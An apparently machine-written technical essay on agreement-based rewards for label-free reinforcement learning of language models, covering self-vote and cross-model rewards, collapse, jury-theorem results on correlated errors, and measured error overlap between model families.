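# Choosing reference models by family, size and checkpoint for agreement rewards

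## How agreement between models becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a question several times, a program scores each answer, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, developers usually compute the score by comparing the answer with a known solution or by running tests. This requires an answer key, which hard or new questions often lack.

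An *agreement reward* is high when a model's answer matches other answers to the same question, so it doesn't need an answer key. The other answers may come from the same model or from different ones. This method assumes that correct answers tend to match each other more often than wrong ones do. The *policy* is the model in training, and a *rollout* is one sampled response to a question. A *reference model* is another model whose answers help to reward the policy. The *reference pool* is the set of reference models in one training run.

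### The self-vote reward

The cheapest agreement reward uses no reference model at all. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions themselves without their answers. For each question the trainer samples $N$ rollouts, extracts their final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, and takes the most common one as the *pseudo-label* $\hat a$, the answer that training treats as correct:

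$$\hat a=\arg\max_b\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_j=b],\qquad r_i=\mathbf 1[a_i=\hat a]$$

$\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. So the *self-vote reward* is 1 for a rollout if its answer matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't. In the main TTRL runs, 64 rollouts vote and the update uses 32 of them.

To turn rewards into weight changes, most work in this area uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It grades the rollouts for one question against each other by computing an advantage for each:

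$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. If all the rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the policy.

GRPO also has an optional penalty for drifting away from a *reference policy*, normally a frozen copy of the model from before training. Despite the similar names, the reference policy is used only for this penalty, while a reference model supplies the reward.

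On AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. On the AMC competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished more than 20 points above its initial majority vote, even though it was trained to imitate its own majority vote. The trainer takes a new vote at every step, so the labels can improve along with the policy.

### Label accuracy and reward accuracy

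These gains are odd given how often the vote is wrong. At the start of the AIME run, the pseudo-label was correct on only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues explain this by separating two quantities, and He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, write both out in full. *Label accuracy* is the share of questions whose pseudo-label is correct. *Reward accuracy* is the share of rollouts that receive the same reward they would have received from the true answer. For $M$ questions with true answers $a_i^*$, and with $r_{ij}^*$ for the reward that the true answer would give to rollout $j$ on question $i$:

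$$\text{label accuracy}=\frac1M\sum_{i}\mathbf 1[\hat a_i=a_i^*],\qquad \text{reward accuracy}=\frac1{MN}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf 1[r_{ij}=r_{ij}^*]$$

Suppose the true answer to a question is 5, and eight rollouts answer 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 9, 5 and 4. The self-vote label is 7.

| Rollout's answer | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward from the label 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
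| Reward from the truth 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same reward? | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The label is wrong, but four of the eight rewards are right, because the answers 3, 2, 9 and 4 are also wrong and get zero for differing from the label. When the label is wrong, the share of right rewards is 1 minus the share of rollouts that gave either the label or the true answer. Reward accuracy therefore stays high when mistakes are scattered. In the AIME run, it started at 92%, while label accuracy was 37%. These figures imply that only about 13% of rollouts on the mislabelled questions gave either the wrong label or the true answer. This is consistent with Zuo and colleagues' finding that the base model's most frequent answer made up just 16.6% of its predictions.

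I would be careful with that 92%, though, is the natural reaction of anyone who then computes the advantages.

With the label 7, each 7 has an advantage of about +1.3 and every other answer has about −0.8, including the only correct answer, 5. With the true label, the 5 would have had about +2.6 and the rest about −0.4. The four rewards that are correct in this example are all zeros, and the update still pushes the policy toward 7 and away from 5. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly criticizes majority voting for discarding every minority answer, since the correct answer can be in the minority on complex problems. High reward accuracy limits the damage from wrong labels, but only correct labels can steer the policy toward the correct answer.

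### Collapse

The self-vote reward becomes less reliable when training goes on for longer. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics questions, once with the self-vote reward and once with the true answers. Early on, the self-vote run matched or beat the true-answer run on three competition benchmarks. Then the self-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark accuracy fell. The policy's outputs also lost randomness faster than they did with true answers. This failure, in which reward stays high or rises while the accuracy and variety of answers fall, is called *collapse*.

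He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of rollouts across five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. Tuning delayed degradation, but it eventually occurred in nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

Their explanation is that the reward sharpens whatever the policy already prefers. Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout gives the majority answer. If one round of training ran all the way to its optimum, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

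$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective holds the policy to its previous state. Take $\beta=1$, purely for illustration. The answer 7 in the example would go from 37.5% of rollouts to 62%, then 82%, then 92%. Real updates cover only part of that distance each time, but the direction is the same, and nothing in the formula depends on whether 7 is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a false but popular answer earns rewards and gains vote share over the rounds.

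This theory is in some tension with the TTRL results. The proof assumes that the majority answer to a question never changes, in which case the policy could never become more accurate than its initial majority vote. The likely explanation is that training on one question also changes the answers to others. He et al. tested this with a related reward based on the policy's confidence. When they trained on each of 25 problems separately, the policy's top answer changed between right and wrong in only 3 cases. But training on problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong still turned two unseen problems from wrong to right. So the early gains can be real even though training on a single question mostly reinforces the answer the policy already prefers.

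Collapse also depends on dataset size. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 training questions and consistent collapse with 512 or more. AIME 2024 is small enough to be well within the safe range, which probably explains part of TTRL's success there.

Sampling more rollouts can't fix every error in a majority vote. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the vote's errors into sampling noise, which shrinks exponentially as rollouts increase, and cases where the policy's most probable answer is wrong, which no number of rollouts can fix. If a policy gets a question with two possible answers right 40% of the time, a single rollout is wrong 60% of the time, but a vote of 65 rollouts is wrong about 95% of the time. Correcting this kind of error requires information from outside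 the policy. In the experiments of He and colleagues, runs with 32 rollouts per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data.

### Three ways to bring in other models

The training reward can come from another model. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, take the pseudo-label from a majority vote over a single peer model's answers. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, pool the votes of several models, a method they call RLCCF. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use the probability of the policy's response under another model instead of a vote.

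The methods also differ in whether the references change during training. A *frozen reference* keeps the same weights throughout, while a *co-trained reference* is also trained, often on rewards that come from the policy.

| Method | What sets the reward | References | Does the policy vote on its own label? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTRL | Majority of the policy's own rollouts | None | Yes, with every vote |
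| Co-RL | Majority of one peer's rollouts | Co-trained | No |
| RLCCF | Weighted majority of all models' rollouts | Co-trained | Yes, with 16 of 64 votes |
| Cross-Model Entropy | Likelihood of the response under one model | Frozen | There is no label |

**One peer's vote.** Co-RL arranges its models in a ring. Each model $n$ samples $K$ rollouts with answers $a_n^1,\dots,a_n^K$, and model $n-1$ provides its label:

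$$\hat a_n=\arg\max_b\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[a_{n-1}^{j}=b],\qquad r_n^k=\mathbf 1[a_n^k=\hat a_n]$$

With two models, each model's vote labels the other's rollouts. In the eight-rollout example, if the peer votes 5, every reward is correct. If it votes 8, no rollout matches, so all the rewards are zero and GRPO makes no update. If it votes 3, one wrong rollout is rewarded. The peer's vote does as much damage as the self-vote only if it is also 7, so it helps if the two models make different mistakes.

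The separation is still incomplete because the peer trains on the policy's votes, so the policy's mistakes can return to it through the peer one update later. Yang and colleagues' theory for two models includes a stable end state in which both settle on the wrong answer.

**A pooled vote.** RLCCF collects the rollouts of all $N$ models and weights each model by its self-consistency $SC_n$, the share of its rollouts that give its most common answer:

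$$\hat a=\arg\max_b\sum_{n=1}^{N}SC_n\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[a_n^{k}=b]$$

Every model then earns 1 for matching $\hat a$ and 0 otherwise. Yuan and colleagues used four models from different developers with 16 rollouts each, so each policy casts a quarter of the raw votes on its own label. The weights can increase that share. Suppose one policy gives the same wrong answer in all 16 rollouts, while the other three models each give the correct answer 8 times and scatter the rest. The correct answer wins a plain count by 24 to 16, but the wrong answer wins the weighted count by 16 to 12. A collapsing policy becomes more self-consistent, so it gains weight even though its votes are less reliable.

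**Likelihood under another model.** Cross-Model Entropy needs no final answer to compare, so it also works on open-ended requests such as "explain herd immunity". In its simplest form, the reward is the average log-probability that a frozen reference $\pi_\phi$ assigns to the response, where $x$ is the prompt and $z_1,\dots,z_S$ are the response's tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes):

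$$r(y)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log\pi_\phi(z_s\mid x,z_{<s})$$

The main experiments use a finer version that gives each token its own reward, and GRPO compares the rollouts position by position. Models from different developers split text into different tokens, so the method divides each reference token's log-probability among the policy tokens it overlaps, in proportion to the characters they share. If a seven-character reference token covers two characters of one policy token and five of the next, those policy tokens receive 2/7 and 5/7 of its log-probability.

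This softer kind of agreement measures plausibility, which can differ from accuracy. In one failure that Gorbett and Shirazi report, their trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia, then falsely added that it is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast.

The reward can also push the policy to collapse into a narrow range of responses. For the total log-probability of a response, the expected reward equals $-H(\pi_\theta)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi)$, where $H$ is the entropy (the variety) of the policy's outputs and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures its distance from the reference. At a fixed distance, less variety means more reward, and the reward is highest for a policy that always produces the reference's single most likely response. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge this risk and saw no sign of it, but they didn't test long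 runs. They also name GRPO's drift penalty as a safeguard, but their listed training settings set its coefficient to zero.

### Which models belong in the pool

All of these formulas work with any choice of models. Three terms help to describe the options. A *family* is a developer's series of models with related architectures, tokenizers and pretraining data, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. A *base model* is the pretrained model from which developers make fine-tuned versions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B is the base of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A *checkpoint* is a saved set of a model's weights, either from a point in a training run or from a separate fine-tuning.

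A model's name can be misleading about its family. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on a Qwen base, and He and colleagues classify it as a Qwen model. Zuo and colleagues classify a similar DeepSeek model, built on a Llama base, under DeepSeek. For an agreement reward, pretraining lineage seems the better guide, since models that share a base start with the same weights and probably many of the same mistakes.

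Memory and computation also affect the choice. Co-training two models takes about twice the parameters and computation of training one. A frozen reference that votes takes much less, because its votes on a fixed set of questions can be computed once and reused for the whole run. A frozen reference that scores likelihoods has to stay in memory and process every new rollout.

The designer must then choose how many reference models to pool for a given policy, how large they should be, and whether they should be related to the policy. A useful reference is right often enough for its agreement to be evidence that an answer is correct, and it makes different errors from the policy. The models that are easiest to obtain, such as other checkpoints of the policy's own base, may be accurate enough but share too many of the policy's errors.

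## How competence and independence set the accuracy of the reward

A reference's *competence* is its own accuracy on the training questions. A made-up example in which each vote is either right or wrong illustrates the trade-off between competence and shared errors. Three references each have a competence of 70% and err independently, so a mistake by one gives no hint about the others. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of questions, and exactly two are right on another 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%.

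Now suppose that on a random half of the questions all three references copy a single draw. On those questions the vote is only as accurate as one reference, so overall accuracy is ½ × 70% + ½ × 78.4% = 74.2%, and half the gain from pooling is lost. *Error correlation* is the tendency of two models to fail on the same questions more often than their accuracies imply. In this example it is 0.5, the same as the probability of copying. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) similarly converts dependence into correlations for voters who follow an opinion leader.

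In a pool of three references, competence matters more than independence. Three independent references at 60% give a correct majority only 64.8% of the time, which is worse than a single reference at 70%. It takes seven references at 60% to beat that single reference, and they reach 71.0%. If three references at 70% copy each other on half the questions, the majority's accuracy falls about as much as it would if they stayed independent and each dropped to 66.8%. Independence matters more in larger pools. Eleven independent references at 70% reach 92.2%, while eleven that copy half the time reach 81.1%, and adding more like them could never raise accuracy above 85%.

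Unequal competence can also make the majority less accurate than the strongest reference. With independent references at 90%, 60% and 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, almost 11 points less often than the strongest model alone. The two weaker models would each have to reach 75% for the majority to match it. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe the extreme case, in which each new voter is so much weaker than the last that a huge group does no better than a coin flip. Weighting the votes by competence can avoid this loss.

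### The same competence can give very different votes

Copying is only one way for errors to overlap. The table shows what three references at 70% can produce under other patterns.

| How the three references err | Error correlation of each pair | Majority accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never two on the same question | −0.43 | 100% |
| Independently | 0 | 78.4% |
| All copying one draw, half the time | 0.5 | 74.2% |
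| All copying one draw, always | 1 | 70% |
| Always exactly two together | 0.29 | 55% |

In the last row, all three references are right on 55% of questions. On the other 45%, exactly two are wrong, and each of the three possible pairs is wrong equally often, so each reference is wrong on 30% of questions overall. This is the worst possible arrangement for a majority vote, because every wrong vote takes only two errors, the minimum, and no errors fall on other questions. The errors are less correlated than in the copying example, yet the vote is 19 points less accurate. So a measured correlation between pairs is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't determine the vote's accuracy.

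*Bounds on the competence of a homogeneous jury* (2012) derives the range of accuracies a jury can have when the correlations between its members' votes are unknown. It finds that the lower bound can fall below 50% in large juries whose members are modestly competent. For a very large pool of references that are each 70% accurate, the lower bound approaches 40%.

Shared errors also make agreement itself weaker evidence. For independent votes of equal competence $p$, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority with a lead of $d$ votes is right:

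$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. With three independent references at 70%, a 2–1 vote is right 70% of the time and a unanimous vote 92.7%, so training only on the unanimous labels would make the labels more accurate. But if all three references copy a single draw half the time, a unanimous vote is right only 76.1% of the time, and filtering for unanimity keeps most of the errors that the references share.

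### The jury theorem with correlated votes

The classic result behind these figures is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, from 1785. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), $n$ voters choose between two answers. Each is right with the same probability $p$, which is above 1/2, and they err independently. For odd $n$, the majority is right with probability

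$$V_n(p)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

This rises with $n$ and approaches 1. If $p$ is below 1/2, it falls toward 0 instead.

Voters can break the independence assumption without influencing each other. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers don't communicate, but they read the same misleading evidence about the banks and interpret it with the same theories, so most of them make the same mistake. Reference models that learned from much of the same pretraining text can also make the same mistakes, even if none of them sees another's answers.

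A weaker form of the theorem survives. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, reports that Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a very large group still gets the right answer almost surely if the average covariance between voters is small enough. The reason is visible in the variance of the share of right votes. If every pair of voters has error correlation $\rho$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{share right})=p(1-p)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

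Adding voters shrinks the second term in the bracket but doesn't change the first. If the voters are independent, the share of correct votes approaches $p$ on every question as their number grows, so the majority is eventually correct whenever $p$ is above 1/2. When votes are correlated, the share still varies between questions and can stay below 1/2 on some of them, no matter how many voters are added.

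Pivato also describes a 2004 result by Dietrich and List, which shows that voters who all rely on the same few unreliable sources can't be more reliable as a group than those sources, however many voters there are. By analogy, twenty checkpoints of one base model may together be little more reliable than the base model on questions where its pretraining leads them all to a wrong answer.

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, put competence and correlation into one formula. A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on the class of each input, with some randomness in how each tree grows. Breiman defined the strength $s$ of the forest as the average margin of the vote, meaning the share of votes for the right class minus the share for the most popular wrong one. If $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between trees, a large forest's error rate satisfies

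$$\text{error}\le\frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}$$

With two possible answers and voters of equal competence, $s=2p-1$, and applying Chebyshev's inequality to the variance above gives the bound when $n$ is very large. The bound multiplies the correlation by 24 at a competence of 60%, 5.25 at 70%, 1.8 at 80% and 0.6 at 90%. So if competence rises from 60% to 70%, the correlation can more than quadruple before the bound gets worse.

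Breiman expected the bound to be loose, and it is. A very large pool of references that are each right on 70% of questions, and that all copy a single draw on 10% of questions, is wrong on only 3% of questions, while the bound allows 52.5%. I would not use the bound to predict an error rate. Breiman didn't either, and instead used the ratio $\bar\rho/s^2$ as a guide to how forests work, where smaller is better. A pool of three or four language models is also much further from the large-forest limit than a typical forest of 100 trees is.

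### Why more rollouts don't make the answer right

Rollouts from one model are independent draws for a given question and are much easier to get than another model, but the model's accuracy varies between questions. This creates a conflict between independence and competence that Dietrich and Spiekermann call a fundamental tension in jury theorems. If $p$, the probability that a vote is correct, is averaged over all questions, it may well be above 1/2, but the votes are then correlated because some questions mislead everyone. If the question is fixed, the votes may be independent, but $p$ on that question can be below 1/2.

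Suppose each question has only one possible wrong answer, and a model answers correctly in 90% of its rollouts on three fifths of the questions and in 40% on the rest. Its average accuracy is 70%.

| Rollouts in the vote | 1 | 3 | 65 | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label accuracy | 70% | 72.4% | 62% | 60% |

Three rollouts improve on one, but the larger vote is worse than a single rollout because it gets almost all the hard questions wrong. By Dietrich and Spiekermann's third theorem, larger votes keep helping if each accuracy above 1/2 is at least as common as the accuracy equally far below it, so questions at 60% must be at least as common as questions at 40%. The model in the example has many questions at 40% and none at 60%, so it fails this condition. Even where the condition holds, the vote's accuracy approaches a ceiling below 1 unless the model is more than 50% accurate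 on every question.

Breiman proved a similar limit for random forests. As the number of trees grows, the error rate approaches the share of inputs on which the most popular answer in an infinitely large forest is wrong. For rollouts, the limit is the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is wrong, and more sampling can't remove this error. A second model can help because its most probable answer may be different.

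### Do the biases of different models cancel out?

Yuan and colleagues argue that pooling models from different developers goes further and removes their biases. They represent each answer as a point in an embedding space, where a list of numbers stands for the answer's content. They treat each answer from model $n$ as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{answer}=T+b_n+e$$

Here $T$ is the truth, $b_n$ is the bias of model $n$, and $e$ is normally distributed scatter between rollouts, with variance $\sigma_n^2$. If the biases are independent and have a mean of zero, the average answer of $N$ pooled models approaches $T$ as $N$ grows. Yuan and colleagues consider this assumption about the biases reasonable because their models come from different vendors and differ in architecture and training data.

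The assumption is doing nearly all the work. Let the biases have variance $\tau^2$ and correlation $\rho$, and give every model the same scatter $\sigma^2$ and $K$ rollouts. The variance of the pooled average is then

$$\tau^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)+\frac{\sigma^2}{NK}$$

Extra rollouts reduce only the last term. Averaging over the four models that Yuan and colleagues use leaves a quarter of the original bias variance if the biases are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, 62.5% remains, and no number of models can bring it below half. A nonzero mean bias is worse. If all the developers train on web text that repeats the same misconception, the average approaches the truth plus that misconception, and adding models only makes the pool more consistent in that error.

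The argument also has a gap when the assumption holds, because it concerns the average of the answers, while the training label comes from a vote. In the eight-rollout example, the true answer is 5. If half the references answer 7 and half answer 3, their errors cancel and the average is 5, but no vote among them can return 5. Mathematical answers generally don't combine by averaging. Yuan and colleagues treat the most frequent answer as the peak of the distribution of the average, but a vote counts the individual answers, which cluster around each model's own bias.

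Pooling the models' answers still helps in practice. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the four models scored between 48.9% and 65.4% individually before training, and the group's majority vote was right on 81.2%. Part of that gain probably comes from voting over each model's own rollouts. This is good evidence that the four models don't all make the same mistakes, which is a much weaker condition than having independent errors with zero mean. Co-training may also reduce any independence the models start with, because all four learn from the same labels.

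### Harmless and harmful wrong labels

The effect of a wrong label on training depends greatly on whether the policy gives the same wrong answer as its references, a distinction ignored so far. The table uses the rollouts 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 9, 5 and 4 again, with a reference supplying the label. The size of the push is the standard deviation of the eight rewards. In Yang and colleagues' derivation, this is how far one GRPO update moves the log-odds of the rewarded answer, leaving aside the learning rate.

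| Reference's answer | Correct rewards | Size of the push | Pushes the policy toward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (true) | 8 of 8 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 | nothing |
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 of 8 | 0.48 | 7 |

If the reference gives the wrong answer 8, every rollout gets zero reward and the question is merely wasted. If it answers 7, the reward reinforces the policy's most common mistake. If it answers 3, only one rollout matches, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so that rollout gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the total push toward 3 is more than two thirds as large as the push toward 7. Training can therefore strongly reinforce even a rare mistake if the reference also makes it.

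Independence from the policy thus improves the reward even when it doesn't make the labels more accurate. Suppose the labels are right on 78.4% of questions, as with the three independent references at 70%, and the policy's rollouts on every mislabelled question follow the same pattern as the eight above. If the wrong label is always the policy's most common wrong answer, half the rewards on those questions are correct, and overall reward accuracy is 89.2%. If the wrong label never matches a rollout, seven eighths of those rewards are correct, and overall accuracy is 97.3%. In the second case, the mislabelled questions produce no updates, so every update is in the right direction.

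A reference should have low *wrong agreement* with the policy, which is the share of questions on which the two models give the same wrong answer. A reference can be wrong quite often without doing much harm if the policy doesn't make the same mistakes. But it has to be right on some questions that the policy gets wrong, and the policy has to find the right answer in at least one rollout. If the reference correctly answers 5 and no rollout does, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the correct label.

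### Two models that label each other

The calculations above describe a single update. Yang and colleagues also work out where repeated updates lead in Co-RL, when two models take their labels from each other's votes. They consider one question at a time and merge all wrong answers into one. Let $p$ be the probability that a model's rollout is right, and let $C$ of its $K$ rollouts be right, with $K$ odd. One update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-odds of the right answer by

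$$\Delta\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\pm\,\eta\,\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}$$

with a plus sign if the label is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The model's own rollouts set the size of the step, and the label sets its direction.

With a self-vote, the same rollouts determine both. The label is right exactly when more than half the rollouts are right, so on average a training step raises $p$ if it is above 1/2 and lowers it if it is below. Training on the self-vote therefore leads the model to the correct answer to a question only if $p$ starts above 1/2, and otherwise $p$ falls to 0.

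When models A and B label each other, the average changes over time are

$$\dot p_A=q(p_A)\,[2V_K(p_B)-1],\qquad \dot p_B=q(p_B)\,[2V_K(p_A)-1]$$

$V_K$ is the majority accuracy from the jury theorem, and $q$ is a positive factor that is largest at $p=1/2$ and falls to zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$. So A improves exactly when B's accuracy is above 1/2, whatever A's own accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that both models converge to the right answer if $p_A+p_B>1$ and to a wrong one if $p_A+p_B<1$.

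If the models start on the same side of 1/2, they reinforce each other and stay there. If A starts below 1/2 and B above, A rises while B falls, and the outcome depends on which crosses 1/2 first. The proof uses a quantity that stays constant during training to show that the model starting closer to 1/2 crosses first. If their starting values sum to more than 1, that model is A. Once A crosses, both models are above 1/2 and go on to 1.

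Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two models that are right with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 on half the questions, and 0.2 and 0.9 on the other half. Each has an average accuracy of 55%. With self-votes, each model ends up right only on its strong half, so its accuracy falls to 50%. With mutual labels, the two probabilities sum to 1.1 on every question, and both models reach 100%. The gain comes entirely from the models being strong on different halves. If both had 0.9 on the same half and 0.2 on the other, the sums would be 1.8 and 0.4, and mutual labels would leave them at 50%, as self-votes do.

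The result reverses if 0.9 is replaced with 0.6 and the strengths stay on opposite halves. Each model again ends at 50% with self-votes, but with mutual labels the sum is 0.8 on every question and both fall to zero. At (0.6, 0.2), A improves with self-votes but fails under mutual supervision. Co-RL uses 12 rollouts, which with random tie-breaking is as accurate as a vote of 11. B's vote is then right only about 1% of the time, so it almost always pushes A down. A's vote is right 75% of the time, which raises B too slowly to keep either model from falling to zero.

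Mutual labels enlarge the region in which both models end up right from a quarter of all possible starting points to half, but they enlarge the region in which both end up wrong by the same amount. If starting points were spread evenly, half the models would end up right on average under either method, so the theorem doesn't establish a general advantage for mutual labels. They help when the model that is right tends to be right by a wider margin than the other is wrong. That seems plausible for competent models on questions within their reach, but much less so on the hardest ones.

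The same equations describe a frozen reference if B's learning rate is zero, in which case the policy converges to B's majority answer. With B frozen at 0.6, a policy that starts at 0.2 converges to the correct answer, whereas co-training would lead both models to a wrong one. But freezing B at 0.2 leads even a policy that starts at 0.9 to a wrong answer, which co-training would have prevented. Freezing therefore makes sense when the reference is clearly more competent than the policy, and is risky when the reference is weaker.

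The theory's least realistic step is treating all wrong answers as the same answer. For the self-vote, this makes the threshold of 1/2 too strict. A policy that gives the right answer in 30% of its rollouts will still label the question correctly if no wrong answer appears in more than 10%. For two models, this step rules out harmless wrong labels, because any wrong vote by B counts as a reward for every wrong answer from A.

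The outcome for (0.6, 0.2) reverses when the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the correct answer is 5 and A answers 7 whenever it is wrong. If B also answers 7 when it is wrong, the theorem holds exactly and both models end up wrong. If B instead answers 8 when it is wrong, its usual vote of 8 matches none of A's rollouts, so A does not change. A's occasional vote of 7 likewise has no effect on B, while its more frequent vote of 5 rewards B's few correct rollouts. Training can reinforce only the correct answer, because it is the only one both models give. Both models therefore end up right, as long as neither starts to make the other's mistake.

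The number of possible answers affects how well a second model protects against rewarding wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always agree. On a question with four options, two models that pick independently and evenly among the wrong ones agree a third of the time. If the answer can be any of hundreds of numbers, accidental matches are rare, and a shared wrong answer usually means that the same feature of the question misled both models.

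## Measuring how independently two models err

A designer can test a candidate reference before training by giving it and the policy the same questions, with an answer key for this test only. Each question then falls into one cell of a two-by-two table: both models are right, only the first is, only the second is, or both are wrong. Yang and colleagues ran this test on untrained base models, using 500 problems from the harder levels of the MATH competition dataset and one sampled answer per problem. Their percentages for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B work out to these counts:

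| Outcome | Problems | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 159 | 31.8% |
| Exactly one right | 156 | 31.2% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 173 | 34.6% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 12 | 2.4% |

*Complementarity*, the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is correct, is 31.2% here. On these questions, one model could correct the other. Wrong agreement is 2.4%, or 12 questions, and on these an agreement reward would reinforce a shared mistake. A *perfect selector*, which picks the right answer whenever either model gives it, would score 63.0%.

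*Cohen's kappa* measures how much more often than chance two models succeed or fail together. If $o$ is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their accuracies, then

$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e},\qquad e=p_Ap_B+(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

For this pair, $o$ is 68.8%. The accuracies are about 52% and 43%, so models with independent errors would have matched on about 49.8% of problems, which gives a kappa of 0.38. A kappa of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the models always fail on the same problems. For two equally accurate models, kappa equals the error correlation in the previous section.

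### What the 500 problems show

Yang and colleagues compared twelve pairs of models. The table shows the nine that include Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen2.5-7B.

| Pair | Relation | Kappa | Complementarity | Wrong agreement | Perfect selector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B and a second copy | Same model | 0.56 | 22.0% | 4.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Same family | 0.52 | 24.2% | 4.2% | 63.2% |
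| Qwen2.5-3B and MiniCPM3-4B | Different family | 0.41 | 29.4% | 4.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini | Different family | 0.38 | 31.2% | 4.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B | Different family | 0.38 | 31.2% | 2.4% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and a second copy | Same model | 0.58 | 19.0% | 5.2% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | Same family | 0.51 | 24.2% | 3.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Same family | 0.51 | 24.4% | 4.0% | 70.4% |
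| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Different family | 0.42 | 29.4% | 1.8% | 71.4% |

The first two measures separate all twelve pairs by family. Every cross-family pair has a kappa of at most 0.42 and complementarity of at least 29.4%. Every same-family pair or pair of copies has a kappa of at least 0.51 and complementarity of at most 24.6%. Both measures come from the same cells and correlate at −0.98, so they don't confirm the split independently. The same-family pairs are all Qwen models, so the result may not hold for other families.

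Wrong agreement follows model family less closely. MiniCPM3-4B, a small Chinese model, gives the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5-3B on 4.4% of problems, exactly as often as a second copy of Qwen2.5-3B does. Two copies of Llama-3.1-8B give the same wrong answer on only 3.0% of problems, less often than two of the cross-family pairs. The Llama models have the lowest wrong agreement with both Qwen models, but the counts are small. The difference between 4.4% and 2.4% is 22 problems versus 12, which is close to what chance alone could produce.

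A perfect selector would do better with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B (74.6%) than with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (71.4%), even though the second pair has higher complementarity. Complementarity counts the problems on which either model could correct the other. Qwen2.5-7B is right on about 65% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B on about 48%, so most of the second pair's 29.4% complementarity comes from problems where Qwen could correct Llama. Llama could correct Qwen on only about 6% of all problems, while a second sample from Qwen could correct the first on 9.5%. The designer of an agreement reward should therefore report the share of problems that the reference gets right and the policy gets wrong.

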